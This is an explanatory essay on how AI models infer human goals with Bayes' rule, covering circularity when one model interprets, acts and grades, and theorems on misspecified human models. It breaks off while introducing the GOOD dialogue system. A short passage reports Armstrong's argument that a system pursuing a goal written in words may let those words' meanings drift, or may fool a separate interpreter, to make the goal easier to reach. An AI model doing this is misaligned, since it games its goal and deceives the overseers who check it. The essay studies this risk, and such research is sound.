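# Circularity in inferring human goals with language models

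## How a system infers a goal, and where the language model's assumptions enter

Goal inference means working out what a person wants from what they say and do. Any AI assistant has to do some of it, because people asking for help leave much of what they want unsaid. Any method relies on assumptions about which goals are common and how people with a given goal tend to talk and act. Engineers used to write these assumptions by hand. Now they often come from a language model, a neural network trained to predict text and usually trained further to act as an assistant. The same model may then act on the inferred goal and even grade the result, in which case a mistake about people can go unnoticed at every stage.

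Suppose a teacher preparing a proofreading exercise pastes a paragraph with a dozen spelling mistakes into a chat assistant and asks for a version twice as long. The assistant returns a longer paragraph with perfect spelling. The teacher replies that it should stay the way it was, and the assistant restores the original phrasing but still corrects the spelling, as if the teacher had objected to the tone. Each guess seemed reasonable. Most people who paste misspelled text into an assistant probably welcome corrections, but this teacher needed the mistakes for the exercise.

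The teacher is hypothetical, but models do have trouble with such requests. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed group and three Chinese universities, has 1,012 requests that conflict with habits models learn in training, including requests for deliberately flawed text. On the English requests for flawed text, OpenAI's o3 scored 88% at its high reasoning setting, while Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a small open model, scored 14%. Both models are now old. The requests also stated the odd wish outright, which the teacher did not, so the scores measure whether models can overcome their habits more than whether they can infer a goal.

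Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, describe a pattern closer to the teacher's case. In a "silent mismatch" the assistant serves a different goal from the one the user had, and the answer is plausible enough that neither side notices. They used language models to label 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. By these labels, 63% of the conversations contained some kind of failure, and in 79% of those failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem. When newer models answered 2,000 one-message requests from the same collection, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, though most of the remaining failures were still invisible. These figures could undercount silent mismatches, because if the labelling models shared the assistant's idea of what a user wanted, they would label a missed goal as a success.

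### Bayes' rule for goals

The standard formal treatment uses Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise a probability in the light of evidence. Write g for a goal and u for what the person said or did:

P(g|u) = P(u|g) P(g) / Σ P(u|g′) P(g′), where the sum runs over every goal g′ on the system's list

P(g) is the prior, the probability of a goal before considering the person's words or actions. For the teacher, it is the share of people pasting misspelled text who want the misspellings kept. P(u|g) is the likelihood, the probability that a person with that goal would send this message. Multiplying the two and dividing by the sum of these products over all goals gives P(g|u), the posterior, or the probability of the goal after the message. The goals included in that sum are the hypothesis set. The likelihoods express the system's assumptions about how goals lead to words and actions,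 which make up its human model. Misspecification is a mismatch between that model and how people really behave.

For two competing goals, the rule simplifies to multiplying the odds before a message by the ratio of the two likelihoods to get the odds after it. If users with either goal would send the message equally often, the ratio is one and the odds stay the same.

An ordinary chat assistant does not write this calculation out, and it may not do anything like it internally. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, examined a small model, Gemma-2 9B, on a flight recommendation task. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. Before fine-tuning, the model did little better than chance, and simple probes of its internal activity did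 not detect a prior or a posterior. After fine-tuning on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant, the model agreed with that assistant 84% of the time, and the probes could recover approximate priors and posteriors from its middle layers. Fine-tuning on the users' true choices instead led to 69% agreement. So "the model's prior" refers to something measurable in some systems, while in others it is shorthand for the assumption that would explain the system's behaviour.

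### What designers used to supply

In older systems, people specified every term. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013) describes work that Microsoft began in 1993 and that led to the Office Assistant in Office 97. The prototype for Excel covered about 40 problems a user might be having. Experts helped estimate how likely a user with each problem was to show each clue, such as a sudden pause, a search through several menus, or an undone command. Anyone who doubted an estimate could find and change it.

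Estimating likelihoods one at a time becomes hopeless once people can take long sequences of actions, so researchers turned to a general formula. Noisy rationality, also known as the Boltzmann model, assumes that better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(a|g) ∝ exp(β · U(a,g))

Here U(a,g) measures how well action a serves goal g, and β sets how reliably people pick the better action. If one action scores one unit higher than another and β is 1, a person is about 2.7 times as likely to take it. With β at 3 the factor is about 20, and with β at 0 people choose at random. The designer still lists the goals and sets the prior, but the formula now produces the likelihoods. Inverse planning works backwards from the observed actions to the goal that would have led someone to plan them.

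People do not err in the way the formula assumes. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, point out that people plan a few steps ahead, commit to the plan and sometimes get stuck. In one of their puzzles, an agent wants a blue gem and uses its first key on a door that brings the gem closer, when it should have collected two other keys first. Their system models a planner that searches a limited distance ahead, and it identifies the blue gem as the goal even though the plan fails. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, add that people can be biased, short-sighted or unaware of what they want. They also doubt that any designer can list every goal in advance.

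A fixed list of goals does have advantages. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), one component had a complete list of 30 recipes and 300,000 example action sequences, most of them for training. It named the right recipe in 86.8% of held-out cases. But if a cook made a dish that wasn't on the list, it would still name one of the 30. Conversation makes this problem worse because goals take shape as people talk, and nobody could list such goals beforehand. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shopper who starts with "buy cake ingredients", narrows that to a vanilla cake for twelve, and mentions only after a question that it must contain no dairy.

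### Where the language model replaces the designer

A language model can fill in each of the designer's three contributions.

- **The hypothesis set.** The system prompts the model to list what the person might want.
- **The prior.** The system asks the model how probable each goal is before the evidence comes in.
- **The likelihood.** The system has the model play a person with a given goal and checks how probable the observed message then is, as in GOOD, the dialogue system that Ma and colleagues built.

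Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, designed a system in which the language model can supply all three. They did this because researchers had to define the possible goals by hand, which limited what a system could infer, as the shopper example illustrates.

Commercial assistants make the same substitution less formally. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) tells Claude models to look for "the most plausible interpretation" of what people want and to ask when a request is truly ambiguous. It also recommends imagining that 1,000 different users had sent the same message. If the message asks which household chemicals make a dangerous gas, most of those users are probably curious or worried about safety, and a few may mean harm. This is an estimate of P(g|u), but unless the context supplies figures,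 the model itself supplies the proportion of users with each goal.

Language models can now do the arithmetic this inference requires. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models the prior and enough information to work out the likelihoods in invented worlds with eight classes of protein, then asked for the posterior after each experiment. The models did badly without step-by-step reasoning, but recent open models that used it came close to the exact answer, and their occasional errors were mostly slips in calculation. When the likelihoods had no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the ideal result only when it ran code. If such a model misreads the teacher, its inputs are probably wrong.

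The same study includes a test that cannot detect wrong inputs. In a game of Twenty Questions about animals, no outside table gives the probability of a "yes" for each animal, so Filbry and colleagues took those probabilities from the model and checked whether its final beliefs followed from them. They describe this as a test of internal consistency. A model could pass it with badly wrong probabilities for animals, just as it could pass the equivalent test for goals with badly wrong assumptions about teachers.

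### A goal that one user in a hundred has

An example shows how much the inputs matter. Suppose that 1% of the people who send a request like the teacher's want the mistakes kept, and the rest want clean text. Keeping the mistakes is then an atypical goal, with a prior of 0.01 and starting odds of 1 to 99. Suppose also that each further message from the teacher is three times as likely to come from someone with the atypical goal as from someone who wants clean text. After four messages the odds are 81 to 99, a probability of 45%, and after a fifth they are 243 to 99, a probability of 71%.

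Suppose the model underrates the evidence and treats each message as favouring the atypical goal by only 1.2 to 1, perhaps because it takes most of the complaints to be about tone. The odds then reach about 95 to 99 after 25 messages, and the atypical goal becomes the more likely one on the 26th. A model can also misjudge which goal the evidence favours. If the teacher types a few more misspelled words to show what is needed, the model may count them as signs of a poor speller who needs help.

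| How the model weighs each message | Probability of the atypical goal after 5 messages | Messages needed to pass 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 in favour (correct) | 71% | 5 |
| 1.2 to 1 in favour | 2.5% | 26 |
| No evidence either way | 1% | never |
| 3 to 1 against (backwards) | 0.004% | never |
| Goal missing from the hypothesis set | 0% | never |

The missing goal is the hardest of these to spot from the system's output. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the goals on the list, even if the right one is missing. If the list holds only "clean and formal" and "clean and chatty", the teacher's complaints may make the system nearly certain of one of them.

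A bad prior does less damage than a bad likelihood. Suppose the model weighs each message correctly but puts the atypical goal at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100. It then needs nine messages instead of five. If the prior is correct but the likelihood ratio is 1.2 instead of 3, it needs twenty-six. More conversation can correct a bad prior but not a bad likelihood, because the model misreads each new message in the same way.

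All of this favors the system because it assumes that each message brings fresh evidence. A teacher who repeats one complaint five times has not supplied five messages' worth. Few users would write even five messages. Potts and Sudhof found that 63% of the conversations in their sample contained only one. Models may also stop updating correctly in long conversations. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models inferred hidden facts about other players during a game, such as an opponent's type or secret card. Their updates were roughly Bayesian at first but became less so as play went on. Models can also overreact to evidence. In *BayesBench* (2026), which tested seven open models on evidence that arrived over several turns, larger models were better at recovering user types but could overreact to a run of coin flips. The 26-message case is therefore best taken as arithmetic,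 with little bearing on what a real assistant would conclude by then.

### What makes an inference circular

Circularity occurs when a model's assumptions about people are used both to produce an interpretation and to check it. Suppose a developer wants to know whether the assistant serves teachers well. Real teachers are slow and expensive to recruit, so the developer has a language model play the teacher, as a "simulated user", and has the same model grade the conversation. If the model assumes that people want clean spelling, the simulated teacher approves of the corrected paragraph and the grader gives it full marks. Running the test ten thousand times would give the developer a more precise score but no information about the missing goal.

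Evidence breaks the circle when it can count against the model's assumptions without first being interpreted through them, as with a choice whose meaning is plain or a goal that someone recorded before the conversation began. Input from a real person does not automatically meet this condition. The teacher's complaint came from outside the model, but the model's likelihood led the system to treat it as a remark about tone.

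Relying on a prior is a different matter, and every inference does it. Bayes' rule requires a value for P(g), and treating all goals as equally likely is also a choice of prior. That choice depends on how the goals are worded. If the list contains "fix the spelling" in three phrasings and "keep the mistakes" in one, equal shares give the first goal three quarters of the probability. Observation alone cannot identify the goal, since theorists have proved that the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and mistakes. A doctor who starts from the known frequency of a disease also relies on a prior, but this is not circular, because the frequency came from patients and data from new patients can correct it.

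An assistant with an accurate prior can also fail someone. Suppose a survey of real users confirms that one in a hundred wants the mistakes kept. An assistant that corrects the spelling is then right 99 times and wrong for the teacher. The assistant can address this by weighing that probability against the harm of a misreading. If a clarifying question always settles the matter, asking is worthwhile when a misreading would be more than a hundred times as bad as the inconvenience of the question. Tidied spelling probably falls below that threshold, and deleting someone's only copy of a file is well above it. Anthropic weighs stakes in a similar way when it tells Claude to treat a reply as a policy for everyone who might plausibly have sent the message. Current assistants may still ask too rarely. In the 2,000-request sample, Potts and Sudhof's labelling models flagged 39.5% of the original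 ChatGPT replies for going ahead without clarifying, and 21.7% of the replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

People can fall into a similar loop without a language model. Before building Lumière, Horvitz and colleagues had human experts watch Excel users' screens from another room, guess what the users were trying to do, and send them advice. Users often took wrong advice seriously and began trying the features it mentioned. The experts saw this as a sign that they had guessed correctly and sent more advice like it. The researchers could tell that the confirmation was false because they had set the users' tasks.

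## Mathematical results on inferring goals from behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot reveal a person's goal. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that tries to infer people's goals from their actions. A system's human model has to supply the information that behaviour doesn't, and it will never be exactly right. Other theorists have worked out how much damage a slightly wrong model can do. Their answers range from very little to almost total, mostly because they set the problem up differently.

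### Any goal can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with two unknowns. A reward R gives a score to every action in every situation, and stands for what the person wants. A planner p turns a reward into behaviour, and it contains everything that lies between wanting and doing, such as skill, habit and bias. The behaviour is a policy π, a full list of what the person does in each situation. A planner and a reward form a compatible pair if the planner, applied to that reward, produces the person's behaviour:

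p(R) = π

The observer in their proof already knows the whole policy π and can predict every action, so more data would not help. The observer still has to split the behaviour into a planner and a reward. But for any behaviour and any reward, some planner makes the two compatible, because a planner can ignore the reward it is given and always produce π.

The teacher who tells the assistant to leave the text as it was may want the mistakes kept and be good at asking for it, or may want perfect spelling and be terrible at asking for it. Both explanations predict the same messages.

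Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every score in a reward is harmless because it leaves the best action unchanged. Other rewards predict the same behaviour in one environment but different behaviour in another, so an observer can distinguish them by watching the person in more environments. That remedy fails here, because a planner that ignores the reward it is given can match the person's behaviour in every environment. The resulting loss can also be large. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a system does for someone whose reward it cannot determine, under some reward the loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

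All this concerns what is possible, and Bayes' rule deals in what is probable, so it might seem to offer a way out. It needs a likelihood, though, and the likelihood of some behaviour given a reward is an average over planners:

P(π|R) = Σ P(π|R,p) P(p), where the sum runs over every planner

The left-hand side can't be computed without P(p), a prior over planners. The likelihood P(u|g) in the earlier example depends on a whole set of beliefs about how people work, although it looked like a single number that a system could get right or wrong.

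Suppose there are only two goals, keeping the mistakes and removing them, and only two planners. Direct teachers ask for what they want, and contrary teachers ask for the opposite. The likelihood of a message asking the assistant to leave the text alone is the share of direct teachers if the goal is to keep the mistakes, and the share of contrary teachers if the goal is to remove them. If three quarters of teachers are direct, the message favours keeping the mistakes by 3 to 1, which was the correct figure in the earlier example. If half are direct, the message is no evidence either way, and if a quarter are, it favours removing the mistakes by 3 to 1. The rows of the earlier table, except the one for the missing goal, therefore amount to different priors over planners.

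Further messages may not help. If contrary teachers are contrary every time, five messages provide exactly as much evidence as one. In that case, a goal that starts with a probability of 1% rises to about 3% after the first message and stays there however long the conversation lasts.

Armstrong and Mindermann also give a more realistic example than the contrary teacher, in which both accounts of the behaviour are reasonable. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, kings over tens. Bob can beat it only if he has the other two tens, and he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing a big pot to him and think, based on his confidence, that he does have them. In this hand the two rewards are exact opposites. Someone who could read the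 procedure Alice followed might be able to tell which reward she was pursuing, as long as they knew what each part of the procedure meant. Watching her play other hands would also help in practice, but an observer would still need assumptions about people to interpret them.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several explanations fit, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. Running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Several absurd pairs are almost that simple, because a program for the behaviour needs only a few extra lines to produce them.

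| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and produces the observed behaviour | Zero for everything | The teacher wants nothing and types complaints out of habit |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Every message is exactly what the teacher wanted to send, slips included |
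| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | The teacher always does the one thing the teacher least wants |

A preference for simplicity also does not distinguish a sensible account of someone's goals from one that reverses them. Suppose we start with the pair of planner and reward that a thoughtful human judge would endorse. If we reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it again before planning, the two changes cancel, so the behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer. The new pair describes a person who wants the opposite of everything the judge thought and consistently fails to achieve it.

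These results assume a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest code of all, but that would build the answer into the language. Measuring simplicity by a program's running time as well as its length still doesn't single out the sensible pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture but do not prove that the sensible pair is much more complex than the absurd ones, since it has to record how strong each bias is, for instance why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. If they are wrong, a preference for simplicity still wouldn't help in choosing between the sensible and absurd pairs, because they would tie.

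People routinely judge each other's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions that did not come from observation alone. These "normative assumptions", as they call them, determine what counts as a person's goal and what counts as a mistake. For example, most people assume that someone who burns dinner wanted to eat it.

### Christiano's "easy" version of the problem

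Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, reaches a similar conclusion from a thought experiment in which we have unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem" and considers it wide open. Asking the person does not solve the problem, because the table already includes their answer to every possible question, and those answers can contain mistakes too.

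He argues that a more accurate model of a person is always better for predicting or imitating them. But a perfectly accurate model also reproduces their mistakes. To help people do better than they would alone, a system has to identify which parts of their behaviour to discard, and making the model more accurate doesn't help with that. The model of human error is therefore, in his words, "the main affair".

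Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. He also does not think that appealing to evolution would solve the problem, because the most likely principled answer to what the human brain optimises is something like reproductive success, and hardly anyone wants an assistant that pursues that on their behalf.

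He also expected ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictors of human behaviour without solving this problem. Language models are such predictors, at least for text, although experiments have found that they make systematic errors in predicting people. Their training begins with prediction, which rewards a model as much for reproducing a teacher's typing errors as for reproducing the teacher's intentions. But the text they learn from contains many passages in which people explain what others wanted and where they went wrong.

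### Language models as a source of the missing assumptions

Armstrong later argued that this text solves the problem he and Mindermann had raised. He was responding to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who doubted that the theorem mattered in practice. Russell said it would be ridiculous to suppose that Garry Kasparov was trying to lose when he won a game against the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997. Armstrong agreed, but said he had sometimes beaten his young daughter at chess by accident while trying to let her win. Context distinguishes the two cases, but a system needs information about what the context means, since a prize in dollars and a prize in Monopoly money are both coloured paper.

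He then tried two prompts on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. In one, Kasparov plays Deep Blue for $700,000 and moves his queen to d3, when d4 would have been better. In the other, he makes the same move against his young daughter, whom he is trying to encourage. Each prompt asks whether Kasparov really wants to win. GPT-3 answered that he definitely did against Deep Blue, but that against his daughter he probably cared more about her enjoying the game. Armstrong concluded that language models have learned human normative assumptions from text, and that a system could use them to infer goals from behaviour.

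Armstrong had two reservations. A model might use the word "flourishing" well in text without meaning what people mean by it, and someone would have to extend such concepts to situations nobody has yet described. One commenter doubted that the link between words and the world would be much of an obstacle. Armstrong replied that a system pursuing a goal written in words has an incentive to let their meanings drift, because some meanings make the goal easier to reach. The commenter answered that this happens only if the system also controls the interpretation. Armstrong thought that a system could also fool a separate interpreter. On either view, the risk is greater when the same assistant both interprets the goal and pursues it.

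Another commenter reran the prompts on two versions of GPT-3. One, text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained further with human feedback, gave the same sensible answers. The other, the original davinci, gave a wide range of creative and mostly useless ones. Evidently, pretraining on human text was not enough to make the model answer sensibly and reliably. OpenAI had chosen whose feedback to use and what to ask the people giving it, and had not published the details. Different choices could have produced a model with different assumptions about people.

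The Kasparov test is also weaker than it looks, because the prompt about the daughter includes Kasparov's aim of encouraging her, which is nearly the answer. The chess move is the same in both prompts, so it cannot explain why the answers differ. GPT-3 was able to interpret a described situation as most people would. A harder test would leave the aim unstated or give Kasparov an unusual one.

More recent evidence supports Armstrong's basic point while limiting what follows from it. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk on her safety work at Google DeepMind, Dragan (2024) recalled an old worry about a robot that is told to clean a room and sweeps away a house of cards. She said that by 2024 Google's Gemini could predict that the owner would probably want to keep it. But developers were not using such predictions as the training target, and were still learning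 rewards from human feedback. She also described a model whose answer was against making people merely think they were happy when the prompt asked for a yes or no with an explanation, but in favour when it asked for only a yes or no. Models have improved since, but where this still happens, the wording of a prompt partly determines which assumptions a system uses.

So a language model removes the indeterminacy by supplying a prior over planners, which gives the likelihood a value. But any prior would do that, including one in which most teachers are contrary. The theorem gives no reason to trust the model's prior more than another, and behaviour interpreted through that prior cannot test it. The model's answers seem sensible to readers, which is some evidence for its prior because readers hold human normative assumptions themselves. This is weaker evidence that the prior is right for people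 unlike those readers. Armstrong and Mindermann cite one study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about which gambles were rational and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument.

The evidence that can break the circle described earlier also needs some interpretation, even when it is a plain choice or a goal that someone wrote down in advance. Such evidence is useful because people share the assumptions that give it meaning, and a language model that lacks those assumptions can fail the test.

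### How much a slightly wrong human model costs

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when the designer's human model is nearly right. They describe a reward by a set of numbers θ, such as how much a person values reaching a place. The learner picks the θ that makes the person's actions most probable under the assumed model. Hong and colleagues measure the model's error by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's true behaviour, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. It is zero when the two match.

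Their Theorem 2 shows that even a tiny error in the assumed model of a person can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For any assumed model, any set of observed actions and any amount above zero, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by less than that amount, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. The observed actions are the ones this person was most likely to take, so the large error is not due to unlucky sampling.

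The proof places the model's errors where they do the most harm. Actions in the theorem are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, so any one action takes up almost none of the total probability. Hong and colleagues imagine a person who matches the model everywhere except in tiny intervals around the actions in the data. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the reward favours either low or high numbers. This person likes low numbers but is overwhelmingly attracted to a tiny interval next to 1. The learner is given one choice, at 1, and infers that the person likes high numbers.

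Hong and colleagues consider such a person contrived, and messages are not continuous. But any particular message is rare, which can have a similar effect. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people who want their mistakes kept would write exactly what the teacher wrote, compared with 1 in 3,000 people who want clean text. The message is then 3 to 1 evidence for keeping the mistakes. Suppose also that a model gives the first figure as 1 in 100,000 but is almost exactly right about everything else. Its divergence for people who want their mistakes kept is about 0.004, which looks excellent, but under the model the teacher's message is 33 to 1 evidence for clean text.

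Theorem 3 is the good news. Under an extra condition, the error in the reward has a ceiling proportional to the error in the model:

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model

The first average is over the data sets the person might produce, and the second is over the situations the person meets. Halving the model's error halves the ceiling. The constant c comes from the extra condition, strong log-concavity, which both the person's behaviour and the assumed model must satisfy. Roughly, the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, must form a single hill that curves by at least a certain amount everywhere. A larger c means a sharper hill and a lower ceiling.

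Hong and colleagues explain the condition with ice cream. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. They also found a simple exception. On a grid of nine squares, moving up from the centre is the best choice when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. Because the same move is best in two separate ranges, the guarantee no longer applies. The same could happen in conversation. A writer might tell an assistant to leave a draft alone because they want no editing, or because they dislike the draft so much that they plan to start again, while a writer who wants moderate editing would not.

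The guarantee can be very loose even when the condition holds. Hong and colleagues derive a further bound for people who are more short-sighted than the model assumes. This bound depends on the discount factor, which is the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. Their grid experiments had five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98. With those figures and a person whose true discount factor is 0.97, the bound on the divergence is 500, which is too high to be useful.

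In experiments by Hong and colleagues, small divergences did go with small errors in the reward. They simulated people who were short-sighted, who underestimated the role of chance, or who were still learning a game. They also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a model to imitate the players. As they moved the learner's assumptions step by step from near-perfect play towards that imitation, the inferred reward became more accurate. This is encouraging, but the learner only had to infer a single number, the position of the pad. The researchers also moved its assumptions directly towards the correct model of the players, which a designer who doesn't know that model cannot do.

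### Why Skalse and Abate reached a gloomier conclusion

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that very mild errors in the human model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. They treat two rewards as close if they rank possible courses of action in nearly the same order. The distance between two rewards is 0 when the rankings agree completely, 1 when they are opposite and about 0.5 when they are unrelated.

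By this measure, even a tiny error in observing behaviour can lead to a bad inference under any human model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, such as noisy rationality. For example, a person who very slightly prefers clean text and one who very slightly prefers mistakes both choose almost at random, so their behaviour is nearly identical although their preferences are opposite. Skalse and Abate prove that other troublesome pairs remain even if people who barely care are excluded.

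They get a similar result when the model has the wrong discount factor, however small the error. For example, a person's reward might include a bonus of 95 for the first step of a detour and a penalty of 100 for the second. With a discount factor of 0.95, the penalty is worth 95 at the outset, so the two cancel. A learner that assumes 0.95 therefore cannot tell whether the person's reward includes them. But if the person's true factor is 0.90, they make the detour 5 points more attractive. If the true factor is 0.949, the gain is only 0.1, but multiplying the bonus and the penalty by 50 brings it back to 5. Errors about how the world responds to actions cause the same problem. Two rewards can be identical on average on a slippery grid, where steps sometimes go diagonally, and opposite on a grid where they never do.

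In noisy rationality, the number β sets how reliably people choose the better action. A learner with the wrong β still recovers the right ranking once it knows the person's behaviour in full, but with little data it learns more slowly or becomes confident too early. In a symmetrical case with two goals, a β that is six times too low weakens evidence of 3 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1, but no positive β can reverse which goal the evidence favours. In the earlier table, the low β delayed the right answer without preventing it.

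Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already found another tolerable error. They showed that a learner that assumes noisy rationality still identifies the best courses of action if people take every action sometimes and, in each situation, take the best action most often, whatever the exact frequencies. A learner that assumes perfect rationality tolerates no error in that assumption.

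The optimistic and pessimistic theorems do not contradict each other. Several differences in the set-up explain why they point in opposite directions:

- Hong and colleagues measure the numerical distance between rewards. A reward and the same reward multiplied by 1,000 are far apart on that scale, although they recommend the same actions, while two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together.
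- Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one reward. Skalse and Abate object that this is false in most real cases, and they let the learner pick any reward that fits.
- The linear bound is an average over data sets. In the later analysis by Skalse and Abate, a single bad pair of rewards is enough for a model to fail.
- Skalse and Abate mostly allow every possible reward. In the experiments by Hong and colleagues only one number was unknown, which leaves no room for a bonus and a penalty that cancel out.

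The last difference probably matters most for language models. Skalse and Abate say that their negative results may disappear if the learner considers only a restricted set of rewards. A short list of plausible goals in plain words restricts the set in this way, and it is unlikely to include anything as odd as a bonus of 95 followed by a penalty of 100. However, the true goal may be missing from the list, as described earlier. Skalse and Abate's objection to log-concavity is harder to answer. They call the condition opaque and point out that Hong and colleagues never establish whether it usually holds.

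### Options people did not have and things they did not notice

A system can also be wrong about what a person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging. The shop also has a cheaper packet with more peanuts, which the shopper never noticed. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

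The error enters through the part of the noisy-rationality formula that compares a choice c with the other options in the set C:

P(c|θ,C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), where r is the reward under θ and the sum runs over every option in C

If the robot adds an option that the person never considered, the sum changes, and the choice becomes evidence against whatever that option offered.

Freedman and colleagues simulated five kinds of mismatch on four small grids, with 24 trials of each kind. They measured regret, the reward the robot lost by inferring the person's goal from the wrong set of options instead of the right one. The median regret was zero for every kind, so most mismatches made no difference to what the robot did. Mean regret was 0.23 or less for all but one kind, in which the robot and the person each had options that the other lacked, and the best option was open only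 to the robot. The mean there was 2.06, and a few trials with very high regret accounted for much of it. In one example, both of the person's routes ran through lava, and the person took the one with slightly less. The robot's list contained that route and several better ones, but not the person's other route, so the robot concluded that the person was looking for lava.

Some mismatches do no harm on average. If a person would make the same choice from either of two sets, and mistaking the first set for the second is as likely as the reverse, the gains and losses cancel exactly. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot err towards assuming too many options, which makes the disastrous case less likely. That advice doesn't always work, since assuming too many options caused the error in the peanut example.

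Chat assistants face a version of this problem. The teacher may not know that they can ask the assistant to keep every misspelling, or may not think to ask. An assistant that assumes every user knows what they could have asked for will infer from the missing instruction that the teacher didn't care whether the misspellings were kept.

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) studies people who see all their options but misunderstand the situation. Someone who has never heard of bike lanes may stand in one, and a naive observer might conclude that this person wants to be hit by a bicycle. In the paper's main example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she could reach through an unlocked building, but she thinks the building is locked, so she goes to the restaurant.

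They turned this into three mazes with passages that some walkers don't notice. In one maze the walker could reach the preferred goal without using a passage, and went there. In the other two the walker settled for the other goal. A learner that considered only rewards counted visits to each goal and inferred the wrong preference with high confidence. A second learner, which also considered whether the walker had noticed the passages, inferred the right one. Of 100 human judges, 70% got this case right, compared with at least 98% in the three easier cases. The human judgments correlated more closely with the second learner's (0.97) than with the first's (0.76), but the correlations cover only four cases, and the instructions had told the judges that walkers might miss the passages.

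This success is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because the learner relied on normative assumptions as well as behaviour to recover the goal and the misunderstanding. Rane and colleagues allowed only two planners, one that notices the passages and one that doesn't, and both head for the preferred goal if they think they can reach it. These assumptions were good ones in this case, but Rane and colleagues accept that a list this short would be inadequate in the real world, where people can misunderstand countless things. A language model could suggest many more possibilities, but the misunderstandings the system considers would then depend on the model's own idea of what people tend to overlook.

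### Conditions that remain untested for language models

None of these papers tested its conditions on a language model's inferences about its users. The experiments used grids, mazes and a landing game, where the researchers could write down the true reward, or at least knew what the player was trying to do. Log-concavity is well defined for a list of goals in plain words only after someone places the goals on a numerical scale, and different scales could give different answers. The condition that the best action should also be the most common one is easier to apply to conversation, where it would require people with a given goal to send the most helpful message more often than any other. That seems doubtful for people who are unsure how to describe what they want.

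The condition closest to a practical test is that the model's predictions should closely match what people actually say. Researchers can measure this, but an average over all users would be misleading, because the divergence in Theorem 3 is for people who have the goal in question. The teacher's protection therefore depends on how well the model predicts people who want their mistakes kept. If a model predicted 99% of users perfectly and had a divergence of 2 for the remaining 1%, its average divergence would be only 0.02, and a developer who looked only at that average would have no reason to suspect a problem.

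## Systems in which a language model supplies the goals or the likelihoods

Several systems use a language model's assumptions about people to fill in the terms of Bayes' rule. In GOOD, the dialogue system by Ma and colleagues, language models list the goals, score the user's messages, simulate the user in tests and grade the outcome. Other systems use a language model only to translate a situation into code, then do the inference with a formula that anyone can read. The two designs fail in different ways, and researchers have so far done little to test either against what real users wanted.

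### How GOOD keeps track of goals

The original version of GOOD comes from Rachel Ma's master's thesis at MIT. Its list of goals starts out empty except for a placeholder, the "Unspecified Goal". The system then repeats these steps for up to 20 rounds:

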